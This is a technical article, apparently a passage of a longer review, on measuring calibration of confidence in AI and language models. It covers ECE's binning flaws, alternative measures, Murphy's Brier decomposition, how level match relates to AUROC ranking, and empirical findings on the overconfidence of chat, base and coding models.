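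The 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues then made both the diagram and ECE popular for neural networks, according to *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration in deep learning. Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on sorting images into 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

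### How ECE can mislead

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal-width bins, both of O's values fall in the top bin, which has a mean confidence of 0.962 and an accuracy of 0.6. ECE falls from 0.374 to 0.362, even though the reports and outcomes are the same.

Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. A bin's weighted gap is the absolute value of the sum of (outcome − score) over its items, divided by *n*. For O, the four wrong answers contribute −3.68 to this sum and the six right ones contribute +0.06. In a single bin they add up to −3.62, which gives an ECE of 0.362. In separate bins their absolute values add up to 3.74, which gives 0.374. Since |*a* + *b*| is never more than |*a*| + |*b*|, splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it the same, but can't lower it.

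With one bin for the whole range, ECE is the distance between mean confidence and accuracy, so it tests only whether the two match on average. Y's ECE would then be 0. Finer bins come closer to testing whether they match at each confidence level, provided there is enough data. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* found that using more bins revealed higher calibration error in recalibrated image classifiers.

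The cancellation can be almost total. An example from Gopalan and Hu can be adapted to a model that gets half its items right, scoring the right ones 0.501 and the wrong ones 0.499. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, and ECE is 0.499. With 15 bins, both groups fall in the middle bin, and ECE is 0. Replacing every score with 0.5 also gives an ECE of 0 with either number of bins, so changing the scores by 0.001 can move ECE by almost half its range.

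Small samples bias ECE upwards. Accuracy in a bin varies by chance around its long-run value, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, deviations above and below that value don't cancel across bins. Suppose F reports 0.6 on many fresh sets of ten questions, and the model has a 0.6 chance of getting each question right. F has perfect item match, but its ECE on these sets averages about 0.12. With 1,000 questions in the bin, the average falls to about 0.012. Finer bins reduce cancellation within each bin but make this bias worse, because each bin has fewer items.

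Hartline and colleagues show that this bias can penalise honest reports. In their example, each item has its own chance of success, somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these chances exactly almost never uses the same number twice. If each value has its own bin, each bin holds one outcome of 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. The honest forecaster's ECE therefore stays at or above 1/3 as the number of items grows, while the ECE of someone who always reports 0.5 shrinks towards 0. They also prove that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never raises ECE or any other calibration measure known before their own. A developer who chose between models by ECE alone could therefore prefer the less informative one.

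ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. An ECE of 0.3 can mean that a model reports 0.9 and is right 60 per cent of the time, or that it reports 0.6 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Overconfidence encourages users to rely on answers they should check, and underconfidence wastes their time on unnecessary checks.

Because ECE weights each bin by its share of the items, it can hide a severe error on a few of them. If a model gives 0.99 to ten items out of 1,000, gets all ten wrong, and those ten have a bin to themselves, they add only 0.0099 to its ECE. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is meant for high-risk uses. In this example it would be at least 0.99. But a single bin with few items can determine this measure, so chance affects it even more than ECE. Guo and colleagues also warn that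 a reliability diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds, a problem solved by printing the counts beside the points.

### Alternatives to equal-width bins

Equal-count bins, also called quantile bins, each hold the same number of items. They help when a model's scores cluster, as when it gives 90 per cent or more to most items. Equal-width bins would then put most items in one bin and leave others with too few to estimate accuracy. With equal-count bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel within a bin, and items with the same score may have to be split arbitrarily between bins. With two bins of five items, one of the six items that O scores at 0.99 joins the four it scores at 0.92 in the lower bin, and ECE is 0.372.

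A smoothed reliability diagram avoids sharp bin boundaries by estimating accuracy at each confidence level from all items, giving more weight to those with nearby scores. The analyst still has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, raise this problem for both bins and smoothing, and turn to plots of cumulative differences instead. These plots show the running total of (outcome − score), divided by *n*, with the items sorted by score. A falling line indicates overconfidence over that range of scores, and a rising one underconfidence. O's line falls by 0.368 over its four wrong answers and rises by 0.006 over its six right ones.

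Smooth calibration error solves the problem of sudden jumps in another way. It is the largest value that

|average of *w*(score) × (outcome − score)|

can take for any weighting function *w* that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the score itself. If *w* could jump freely, it could be +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and the result would be ECE without bins. Because *w* must change gradually, it can't give opposite signs to scores that are almost equal. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth error is about 0.0005, while ECE with ten bins is 0.499. Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a calibration measure should have and say that no known measure has them all. Smooth calibration error lacks only an extension beyond two possible outcomes, which doesn't matter when each item is simply right or wrong.

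The signed mean gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, gives the direction of the error, which ECE does not show. It is +0.362 for O, which is overconfident, and 0 for F. It is also 0 for Y, because it compares only averages. A signed gap near 0 with a high ECE, as for Y, indicates errors in opposite directions at different confidence levels.

Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that rewards honest reports, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It divides the scores into two bins at a random point between 0 and 1, sums (score − outcome) in each bin, squares both sums, adds them and divides by *n*². The final value is the average over all possible dividing points. F scores 0, O about 0.131 and Y 0.32. For independent outcomes, they show that

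expected error = error measured against the true chances + (1/*n*²) Σ μ(1 − μ)

Only the error measured against the true chances depends on the reports, and it is 0 when the reports equal those chances, so no other reports can have a lower expected error. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between report and outcome, also rewards honest reports, but it doesn't shrink to 0 for a calibrated model as the sample grows.

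### Rates from repeated answers

Researchers can also treat agreement among repeated answers as a rate. In 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* compared this approach with stated percentages, using OpenAI's SimpleQA questions and four OpenAI models. The researchers grouped the stated percentages into 15 equal-width bins. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so the models were overconfident.

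For the other test, they drew 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped identical texts and graded only the most common answer. They then sorted the questions by that answer's share of the 100 and divided them into 30 bins of equal size. Accuracy rose with this share for every model, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In both tests, the larger model of each pair was better calibrated than the smaller one.

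The choice of questions may have made the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Among questions where a similar model's stated confidence would be 90 per cent, this rule keeps more of those the model tends to get wrong. Matching exact text has the opposite effect, because it counts "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, which lowers the share of the most common answer.

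In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped answers by meaning instead. They studied base models, which have learned only to predict text, and instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two mathematics datasets, with up to 10,000 from each.

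For each question, the prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. A program extracted the final answer from the short and step-by-step mathematics responses. Another language model extracted the answers from the rest and, for factual questions, grouped those with the same meaning. The confidence score was the share of responses in the largest group, and the outcome was whether that group's answer was right. The paper measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE with a smoothing width of 0.05, which behaves roughly like ECE with bins of that width.

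In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations and found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they gave short or full-sentence answers. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Many instruct models were overconfident. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained further to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from preferences between answers.

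Their explanation starts from the fact that base models learn to predict text. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70 per cent of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60 per cent of them. The model could predict the text better by lowering the probability of its most common answers on these questions, so training should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. To make the correction, the model needs some internal indication of how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Having such an indication is plausible for a question about a capital city, but less so for a problem that takes many steps to solve.

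The paper tested this idea on five base models and one mathematics dataset by training a small add-on for each model to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This supports the explanation, but the paper proves only part of the argument and relies on weaker results for the rest.

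Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. On many school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the 50 responses. Suppose that 60 per cent of the responses to each question agree on the right answer and the others are scattered. A score of 0.6 is then exactly the chance that a single response is right, but it is too low for the most common answer, which is always right. The calibration of a rate from repeated answers therefore depends on whether the user will see the most common answer or just one response.

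The good calibration of base models doesn't carry over to the commercial models that most people use. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, sampled 50 answers per question from five such models and also grouped them by meaning. On SimpleQA, they found:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, share of most common answer |
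|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Counting answers gave a lower ECE than stated percentages for four of the five models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose most common answer made up 83.5 per cent of its responses on average, although its accuracy was 48.2 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ECE from counting ranged from 0.46 to 0.69. The comparison may make stated percentages look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers treated any confidence statement that their program couldn't read as 100 per cent.

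The share of the most common answer is also biased upwards, because the same samples are used to choose the answer and to measure its share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, each has a true share of 0.5, but the more common answer has an average share of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in 50. Wang and colleagues remove this bias by choosing the answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, usually by 0.01 or 0.02.

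A lower ECE is not always a more accurate estimate of the model's calibration. The split-sample method sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most probable one, so on average it slightly underestimates the most probable answer's share. If a model is overconfident, these low estimates bring its confidence closer to its accuracy and make it look better calibrated than it is. Wang and colleagues show that on some questions where the top two answers are close, the split-sample ECE is lower than the ordinary one but further from the value that unlimited sampling would give.

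## Why neither sense implies the other

A model's confidence reports can match its accuracy perfectly even if it reports the same confidence for every answer, which gives no ranking. It can also report higher confidence for every right answer than for any wrong one, with numbers that don't match its accuracy. The ten-question example includes both cases.

Reporter F, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so frequency calibration does not imply discriminatory calibration. Reporter O, which gives 0.99 to the right answers and 0.92 to the wrong ones, has an AUROC of 1.0 but an ECE of 0.374, so discriminatory calibration does not imply frequency calibration.

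DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe reports like F's from someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. These reports are well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a language model that hedges every answer equally.

### Order and values

In a less extreme case, the earlier two-subject benchmark, the scores of 0.9 for history and 0.3 for chemistry match frequencies perfectly but rank outcomes imperfectly, with a pooled AUROC of 0.81.

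Squaring the scores turns them into 0.81 and 0.09. AUROC stays at 0.81, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. Replacing all the original scores with their average, 0.6, keeps ECE at 0 but lowers AUROC to 0.5.

Neither sense implies the other because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while level match depends only on how each score compares with the accuracy of the items that share it. Squaring the scores changes their values but keeps their order. Averaging the scores of several groups removes the order between those groups, but the average still matches the accuracy of the combined group.

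Averaging the reports of two forecasters that match frequencies can also produce reports that fail to match them. DeGroot and Fienberg consider averaging the reports of a constant forecaster with those of a perfect one. In the ten-question example, the perfect forecaster would give 1 to the right answers and 0 to the wrong ones. Averaging these reports with F's gives 0.8 and 0.3. These averages still rank the answers perfectly, but every answer at 0.8 is right and every answer at 0.3 is wrong, so the ECE is 0.24, although both forecasters had an ECE of 0.

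### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between a model's scores and the outcomes, depends on both how well the model ranks outcomes and how well its scores match frequencies. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three parts.

Group the items by score. Let group *k* contain a share *w*ₖ of the items, with score *p*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ. For an item in this group with outcome *y*,

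(*p*ₖ − *y*)² = (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + 2(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)(*a*ₖ − *y*) + (*a*ₖ − *y*)²

Now average over the group. The middle term disappears because the outcomes average *a*ₖ. The last term becomes *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ), the variance of an outcome that is 1 with frequency *a*ₖ. Averaging over all the groups then gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)

Let μ be the base rate, which is also the weighted average of the group accuracies. The second sum equals μ − Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ², and the variance of the group accuracies, Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − μ)², equals Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ² − μ². Substituting one into the other gives

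Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

These three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is how much accuracy varies across scores, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

| Reporter | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
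|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| O | 0.339 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.339 |
| Y | 0.667 | 0.107 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

F has a better Brier score than O, although O separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and F doesn't separate them at all. O's resolution improves its score by 0.24, but its misstated rates worsen it by 0.339. The logarithmic score, another common measure, ranks them the same way. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to the actual outcome, which averages 0.67 for F and 1.02 for O.

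A small change to O's reports would reverse the result. If O reported 0.7 instead of 0.92 for its wrong answers, its ranking would be the same, but its Brier score would be 0.196, which is better than F's. At about 0.775, the two reporters would have the same Brier score, even though F's AUROC would be 0.5 and O's would be 1.0. The Brier score alone can't show whether a model ranks its answers well, so it can't replace separate measures of the two senses.

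Resolution is also distinct from AUROC because it measures how much accuracy differs between groups, regardless of which group has the higher score. Reporter Y's AUROC is far below chance, but its resolution is 0.107 because its yeses and noes mark groups with different accuracy.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes a shortcut for computing reliability and resolution from only three Brier scores: those of the original reports (0.339 for O), the recalibrated reports (0) and a constant report of the base rate (0.24). Reliability is the first score minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second.

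With real data, researchers usually have to group similar scores into bins, and the three terms then don't add up exactly to the Brier score. They leave out the variation of scores within each bin and any relation between those scores and the outcomes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used ten bins to compare confidence signals from Qwen2.5 models, which have up to seven billion parameters. On 842 test questions, they found:

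| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated confidence had the lower ECE but only half the resolution of the other signal. Its calibrated scores stayed near the base rate of 0.28 and never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. It resembled Reporter F in this way. Unlike in the comparison of F and O, the signal with more resolution had the better Brier score, because both reliability terms were small. The table pools the ten combinations, so some of the resolution may come from differences in difficulty between question sets rather than from judgements about individual questions.

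### What perfect level match implies about ranking

Perfect level match does constrain ranking. If accuracy equals confidence at every score, AUROC can't be below 0.5, and we can calculate it from the scores alone.

To derive the formula, draw two items independently and let *P* and *P′* be their scores. Because of level match, the first item is right and the second wrong with probability *P*(1 − *P′*), given the two scores. Averaged over all draws, this probability is μ(1 − μ). AUROC awards such a pair ½ + ½ sign(*P* − *P′*) points, where the sign is 1, 0 or −1. Therefore

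AUROC = ½ + E[*P*(1 − *P′*) sign(*P* − *P′*)] / (2μ(1 − μ))

The two items come from the same distribution, so exchanging *P* and *P′* doesn't change the expected value. The exchange turns *P*(1 − *P′*) into *P′*(1 − *P*) and reverses the sign. Averaging the two versions gives

E[*P*(1 − *P′*) sign(*P* − *P′*)] = ½ E[(*P* − *P′*) sign(*P* − *P′*)] = ½ E|*P* − *P′*|

because *P*(1 − *P′*) − *P′*(1 − *P*) = *P* − *P′*. The result is

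AUROC = ½ + E|*P* − *P′*| / (4μ(1 − μ))

The last term is never negative and is 0 only if all the scores are the same. At a given base rate, AUROC therefore depends only on the average distance between two scores.

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance between two random scores is 1/3 and the base rate is 1/2, so AUROC is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, or 0.83. If instead half the items have a score of 0.5 and half have 0.7, two random scores differ by 0.2 half the time, so the average distance is 0.1. The base rate is 0.6, so AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1/0.96, or 0.604.

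Counting pairs confirms the second result. Suppose 50 answers score 0.5, of which 25 are right, and another 50 score 0.7, of which 35 are right. There are 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 35 × 25 = 875 of them, and 1,150 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (875 + 575)/2,400, again 0.604. These scores have an ECE of 0 but rank right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

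The base rate matters because the same spread of scores separates outcomes better when one outcome is rare. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 in equal numbers have an average distance of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.60. Scores of 0.8 and 1.0 in equal numbers have the same average distance but an AUROC of 0.78, because every wrong answer has a score of 0.8.

The lower limit of 0.5 on AUROC holds only if accuracy matches confidence at each score, not just on average or within a wide bin. Reporter Y's average confidence matches its overall accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.167. When scores are binned, AUROC can be even lower. In the earlier example, where scores of 0.499 and 0.501 share a bin, giving the wrong answers the higher score would leave ECE at 0 but reduce AUROC to 0.

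Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, uses the term "implied AUC" for the AUROC calculated from calibrated scores. It is useful in credit risk, where a bank must estimate default probabilities before it knows which current borrowers will default. In his example, the old data had a default rate of 1 per cent and an AUROC of 0.802, and the bank expects 5 per cent of its current borrowers to default. Multiplying all probabilities by a constant, with a cap at 1, gives the expected average but an implied AUC of 0.950. Methods designed to preserve the old AUROC give the same average with an implied AUC of about 0.80. Matching the expected average is therefore not enough to choose between the two sets of probabilities.

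The implied AUROC is reliable only to the extent that the assumption of level match holds. For Reporter O's scores, which have a mean of 0.962, the formula gives 0.73, but the actual AUROC is 1.0.

### Refinement

DeGroot and Fienberg used refinement to compare forecasters who already have level match. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if relabelling the first's reports, at random if necessary, can reproduce the second's without losing level match. In the two-subject benchmark, relabelling every 0.9 and 0.3 as 0.6 keeps level match. The reverse is impossible, because tossing a coin to replace each 0.6 with 0.9 or 0.3 would create two groups that are both right 60 per cent of the time.

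The least refined forecaster always reports the base rate, and the most refined reports only 0 or 1 and is always right. Roughly, a more refined forecaster puts more of its reports near 0 and 1. Since relabelling of this kind can't increase the average distance between scores, the more refined of two forecasters never has the lower AUROC.

Many pairs of forecasters, however, are not comparable in this way. Consider two reporters with perfect level match and a base rate of 0.5.

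| Reporter | Scores | AUROC | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.3 on half the items, 0.7 on half | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| H | 0 on 10%, 0.5 on 80%, 1 on 10% | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

G has the better AUROC and H the better Brier score. G gives some information about every item, while H gives complete information about a fifth of them and none about the rest. H is therefore the better choice for a user who wants a few answers that need no checking, and G for one who has to divide all the items into a better half and a worse half.

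*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) proves the general result for calibrated predictions with the same mean. It uses the Gini index, a measure of spread that ranks sets of such predictions in the same order as AUROC when outcomes are 0 or 1. If one set is more refined than another, the Gini index and every loss function suited to estimating an average rank the two sets the same way. If neither is more refined, at least one of those loss functions ranks them differently from the Gini index. Delong and Wüthrich therefore recommend choosing between models by a loss function and its decomposition. Even with perfect frequency calibration, no single number fully describes the quality of a ranking, but AUROC remains the direct measure for a user who needs only the order.

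### Why rates are easier to repair than rankings

In Murphy's decomposition, the score *p*ₖ appears only in the reliability term. Replacing each score with the accuracy of the items that have it therefore reduces reliability to 0 and leaves resolution and uncertainty unchanged. DeGroot and Fienberg prove the same for proper scoring rules in general, which reward honest probabilities. Someone who knows how often a weather forecaster is right at each score can correct the scores without knowing anything more about the weather.

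We can use labelled data, meaning items whose outcomes are known, to correct O's scores. Changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.92 to 0 reduces both ECE and the Brier score to 0 and leaves AUROC at 1.0. Remapping scores can't improve F's ranking, because F gives every answer a score of 0.6 and a remapping must give equal scores the same new value. Adding random noise would break the ties, but the expected AUROC would still be 0.5.

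Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecast verification, explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that a low calibration error is not evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can always make the error arbitrarily small. They also show how to improve a forecaster's calibration, using only past outcomes, without losing the expertise in the original forecasts.

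Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, report a case with language models. They trained models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge their own solutions. For Qwen-3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Version | AUROC | ECE | ECE after rescaling | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.408 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.255 |
| After training | 0.637 | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.323 |

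Training improved the ranking but made both ECE and the Brier score worse. The rescaling adjusts all the scores with a single fitted number and keeps their order, so it can't have changed either AUROC, but it removed nearly all of the difference in ECE between the two versions. A developer who looked only at the original ECE or Brier score would have kept the version that ranked its answers worse than chance.

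The asymmetry needs qualifying, because recalibration can improve AUROC if the original scores are in the wrong order. If each of Reporter Y's reports is replaced with the accuracy of its group, the yeses become 1/3 and the noes become 1, which has the same effect on AUROC as swapping them. But Y's reports already divided the answers into groups of different accuracy, and recalibration only put the groups in the right order.

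More resolution does not always mean a higher AUROC either, as G and H show. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) states that better resolution generally raises AUROC, while better calibration without better resolution does not.

The repair also needs enough data to estimate accuracy at each score, and the relation between score and accuracy must hold for new items. O's corrected scores come from only ten answers. If the model later gave 0.92 to a correct answer, the corrected score would be 0, which is further from the truth than 0.92.

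### Whether "true" calibration would include ranking

One might object that Reporter F isn't truly calibrated, because a calibrated reporter would give the model's actual chance of success on each question. In an earlier example, that chance was 0.9 on each of questions 1–6 and 0.15 on each of questions 7–10. Reporting those figures would also rank the questions.

This objection requires item match, in which every score equals the model's chance of success on that item. That is stricter than the usual definition of calibration, which is level match, and F has level match. Dawid uses "well calibrated" for level match in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call it the universal concept of reliability for binary outcomes.

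Item match does imply the best ranking the available information allows. Delong and Wüthrich cite a theorem that the true conditional probabilities have the largest Gini index among calibrated predictions based on the same information. By the spread formula, these probabilities also have the largest AUROC.

But the best available ranking may be poor. With chances of 0.9 and 0.15, two random scores differ by 0.75 in 48 per cent of draws, so the average distance between them is 0.36 and AUROC is 0.875. AUROC is below 1.0 because the model sometimes fails on the easier questions and succeeds on the harder ones. If every question had a 0.6 chance of success, F's constant report would have item match, but its AUROC would still be 0.5. Item match guarantees a perfect ranking only if the model always succeeds on some items and always fails on the others.

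A report made after the attempt can do better than this, because the answer itself may show whether the model has made a mistake.

Multicalibration, which requires level match within chosen groups, lies between level match and item match. In the two-subject benchmark, any scores with level match within both subjects must have a pooled AUROC of at least 0.81, because they are at least as refined as the two subject averages. Gopalan and Hu describe a more general result, that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups ensures low prediction error, which calibration alone does not. The ranking it guarantees depends on the chosen groups. For example, level match within history and within chemistry doesn't require the scores to distinguish one chemistry answer from another.

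## How far the two senses separate in tested language models

Reporters F and O are invented extremes. F gives accurate rates but doesn't rank outcomes, while O ranks them perfectly but gives inaccurate rates. Tested language models fall between the two, and most are closer to O. Their scores usually rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance, often with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.85, but overstate how often the model is right. Low calibration error with weak ranking is less common, and the clearest example appears to involve scores that the researchers had already recalibrated.

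### Answer probabilities in chat models

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) measured both senses of calibration in 14 chat models, ranging from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, all old by current standards. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets with a single letter, and its confidence score was the probability it gave to that letter.

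Plaut and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each dataset and each of two prompt wordings, then averaged the ten figures. Differences in difficulty between datasets therefore can't raise the result, as the difference between history and chemistry did in the two-subject benchmark. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 |
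| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Most of the 14 models were clearly overconfident. The more accurate ones ranked their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21, which is not statistically significant. According to the paper, we can expect ranking to improve as chat models become more capable, but not calibration.

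The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than the evidence for the second. With 14 models, the correlation of 0.83 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. The interval for the correlation of −0.21 is about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error might still fall substantially as accuracy rises.

The lucky guesses described earlier probably explain part of the link between accuracy and AUROC. They may also explain why WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions about which person a sentence refers to, had the lowest average AUROC, 0.58, although the models were about as accurate on it as on the other datasets. Plaut and colleagues suspect that its deliberately tricky wording is the cause, but the number of options may matter as much. Suppose a model always answers some questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. On two-option questions, it can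 reach WinoGrande's average accuracy of 0.59 by guessing on all but 19 per cent of them. Even if its confidence scores perfectly separated the guesses from the other answers, its AUROC would be only 0.66. On the four-option questions of MMLU, where average accuracy was 0.54, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.86.

The rankings were useful even though the rates were wrong. In a second test, Plaut and colleagues let each model withhold its low-scoring answers. A right answer earned one point, a withheld answer zero, and a wrong answer minus two. They set each model's threshold using only 20 questions with known answers, which worked almost as well as using half of all the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. The weakest models' gains are less impressive than they look, because a model that never answers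 scores 0. Llama 2 7B rose from −78.5 to −6.6, but it would have scored higher by withholding every answer.

Two scores from the same model can have almost the same ranking and very different rates. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares scores for 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task, 53 per cent of them right:

| Score | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE |
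|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.973 | 0.644 | 0.442 |
| Belief the model states when asked | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.152 |

Someone could use either score to check the most doubtful placements first, but they would need the stated beliefs to estimate how many placements are right. The mean stated belief is within about 0.01 of the actual share of correct placements.

### Forecasts of success on coding tasks

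Multiple-choice tests measure a model's confidence in an answer it has already picked. Barkan and colleagues tested forecasts instead. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and had the models attempt each task under a separate prompt.

Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before it, and AUROC tended to rise with capability. But most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were neither less overconfident nor better at ranking.

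The Llama and GPT results don't fit Plaut and colleagues' expectation that ranking improves with capability, but differences between the two studies could explain this. Barkan and colleagues used stated percentages rather than token probabilities, and they collected them before the model attempted the task. Programs also rarely pass their tests by luck, so lucky successes do little to lower the AUROC of weaker models in their study.

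Barkan and colleagues also tracked models' forecasts during longer tasks. They ran five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where each task requires fixing a problem in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

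The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, but four models, including GPT-4.1 and o1, ranked the tasks significantly better after submission than after the first call. For GPT-4.1 and o1, the extra information therefore improved the ranking but did little to bring the forecasts closer to the actual success rates.

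As the Claude Sonnet models worked through a task, they at first got better at ranking outcomes but worse at matching frequencies. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. This widened the gap between the two groups, so AUROC improved even as average confidence moved further above the true success rate. Later, confidence on the failing tasks caught up, and AUROC fell below its starting value. For several Sonnet models, AUROC partly recovered when they reviewed their submitted solutions.

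Reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others in either sense. In a further experiment, the models remained overconfident after failures, still predicting success more than half the time when they had failed on half of their earlier tasks.

More information can also improve both senses of calibration together. Kale found that confidence reports made after solving a problem had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC in most domains than reports made beforehand. The difference was largest in mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791, and modest for factual recall. A plausible reason is that working through a mathematics problem exposes difficulties that aren't apparent from the question, while recalling a fact adds little new information.

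### Low calibration error with a weak ranking

The best example of the opposite pattern is the earlier comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, in which stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers but only half the resolution. They also tested a probe, and with 15 bins for ECE the three signals compare as follows on the same 842 questions:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
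|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the signals by ECE gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by resolution.

The low ECE of the stated confidence probably comes from recalibration rather than from the models' own words. The models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and Ghosh and colleagues gave each label a fixed probability. But their discussion of the results refers to "calibrated" verbal confidence, and an appendix mentions calibration for each combination of model and question set, so the scores in the table appear to have been recalibrated. The paper doesn't describe the recalibration map.

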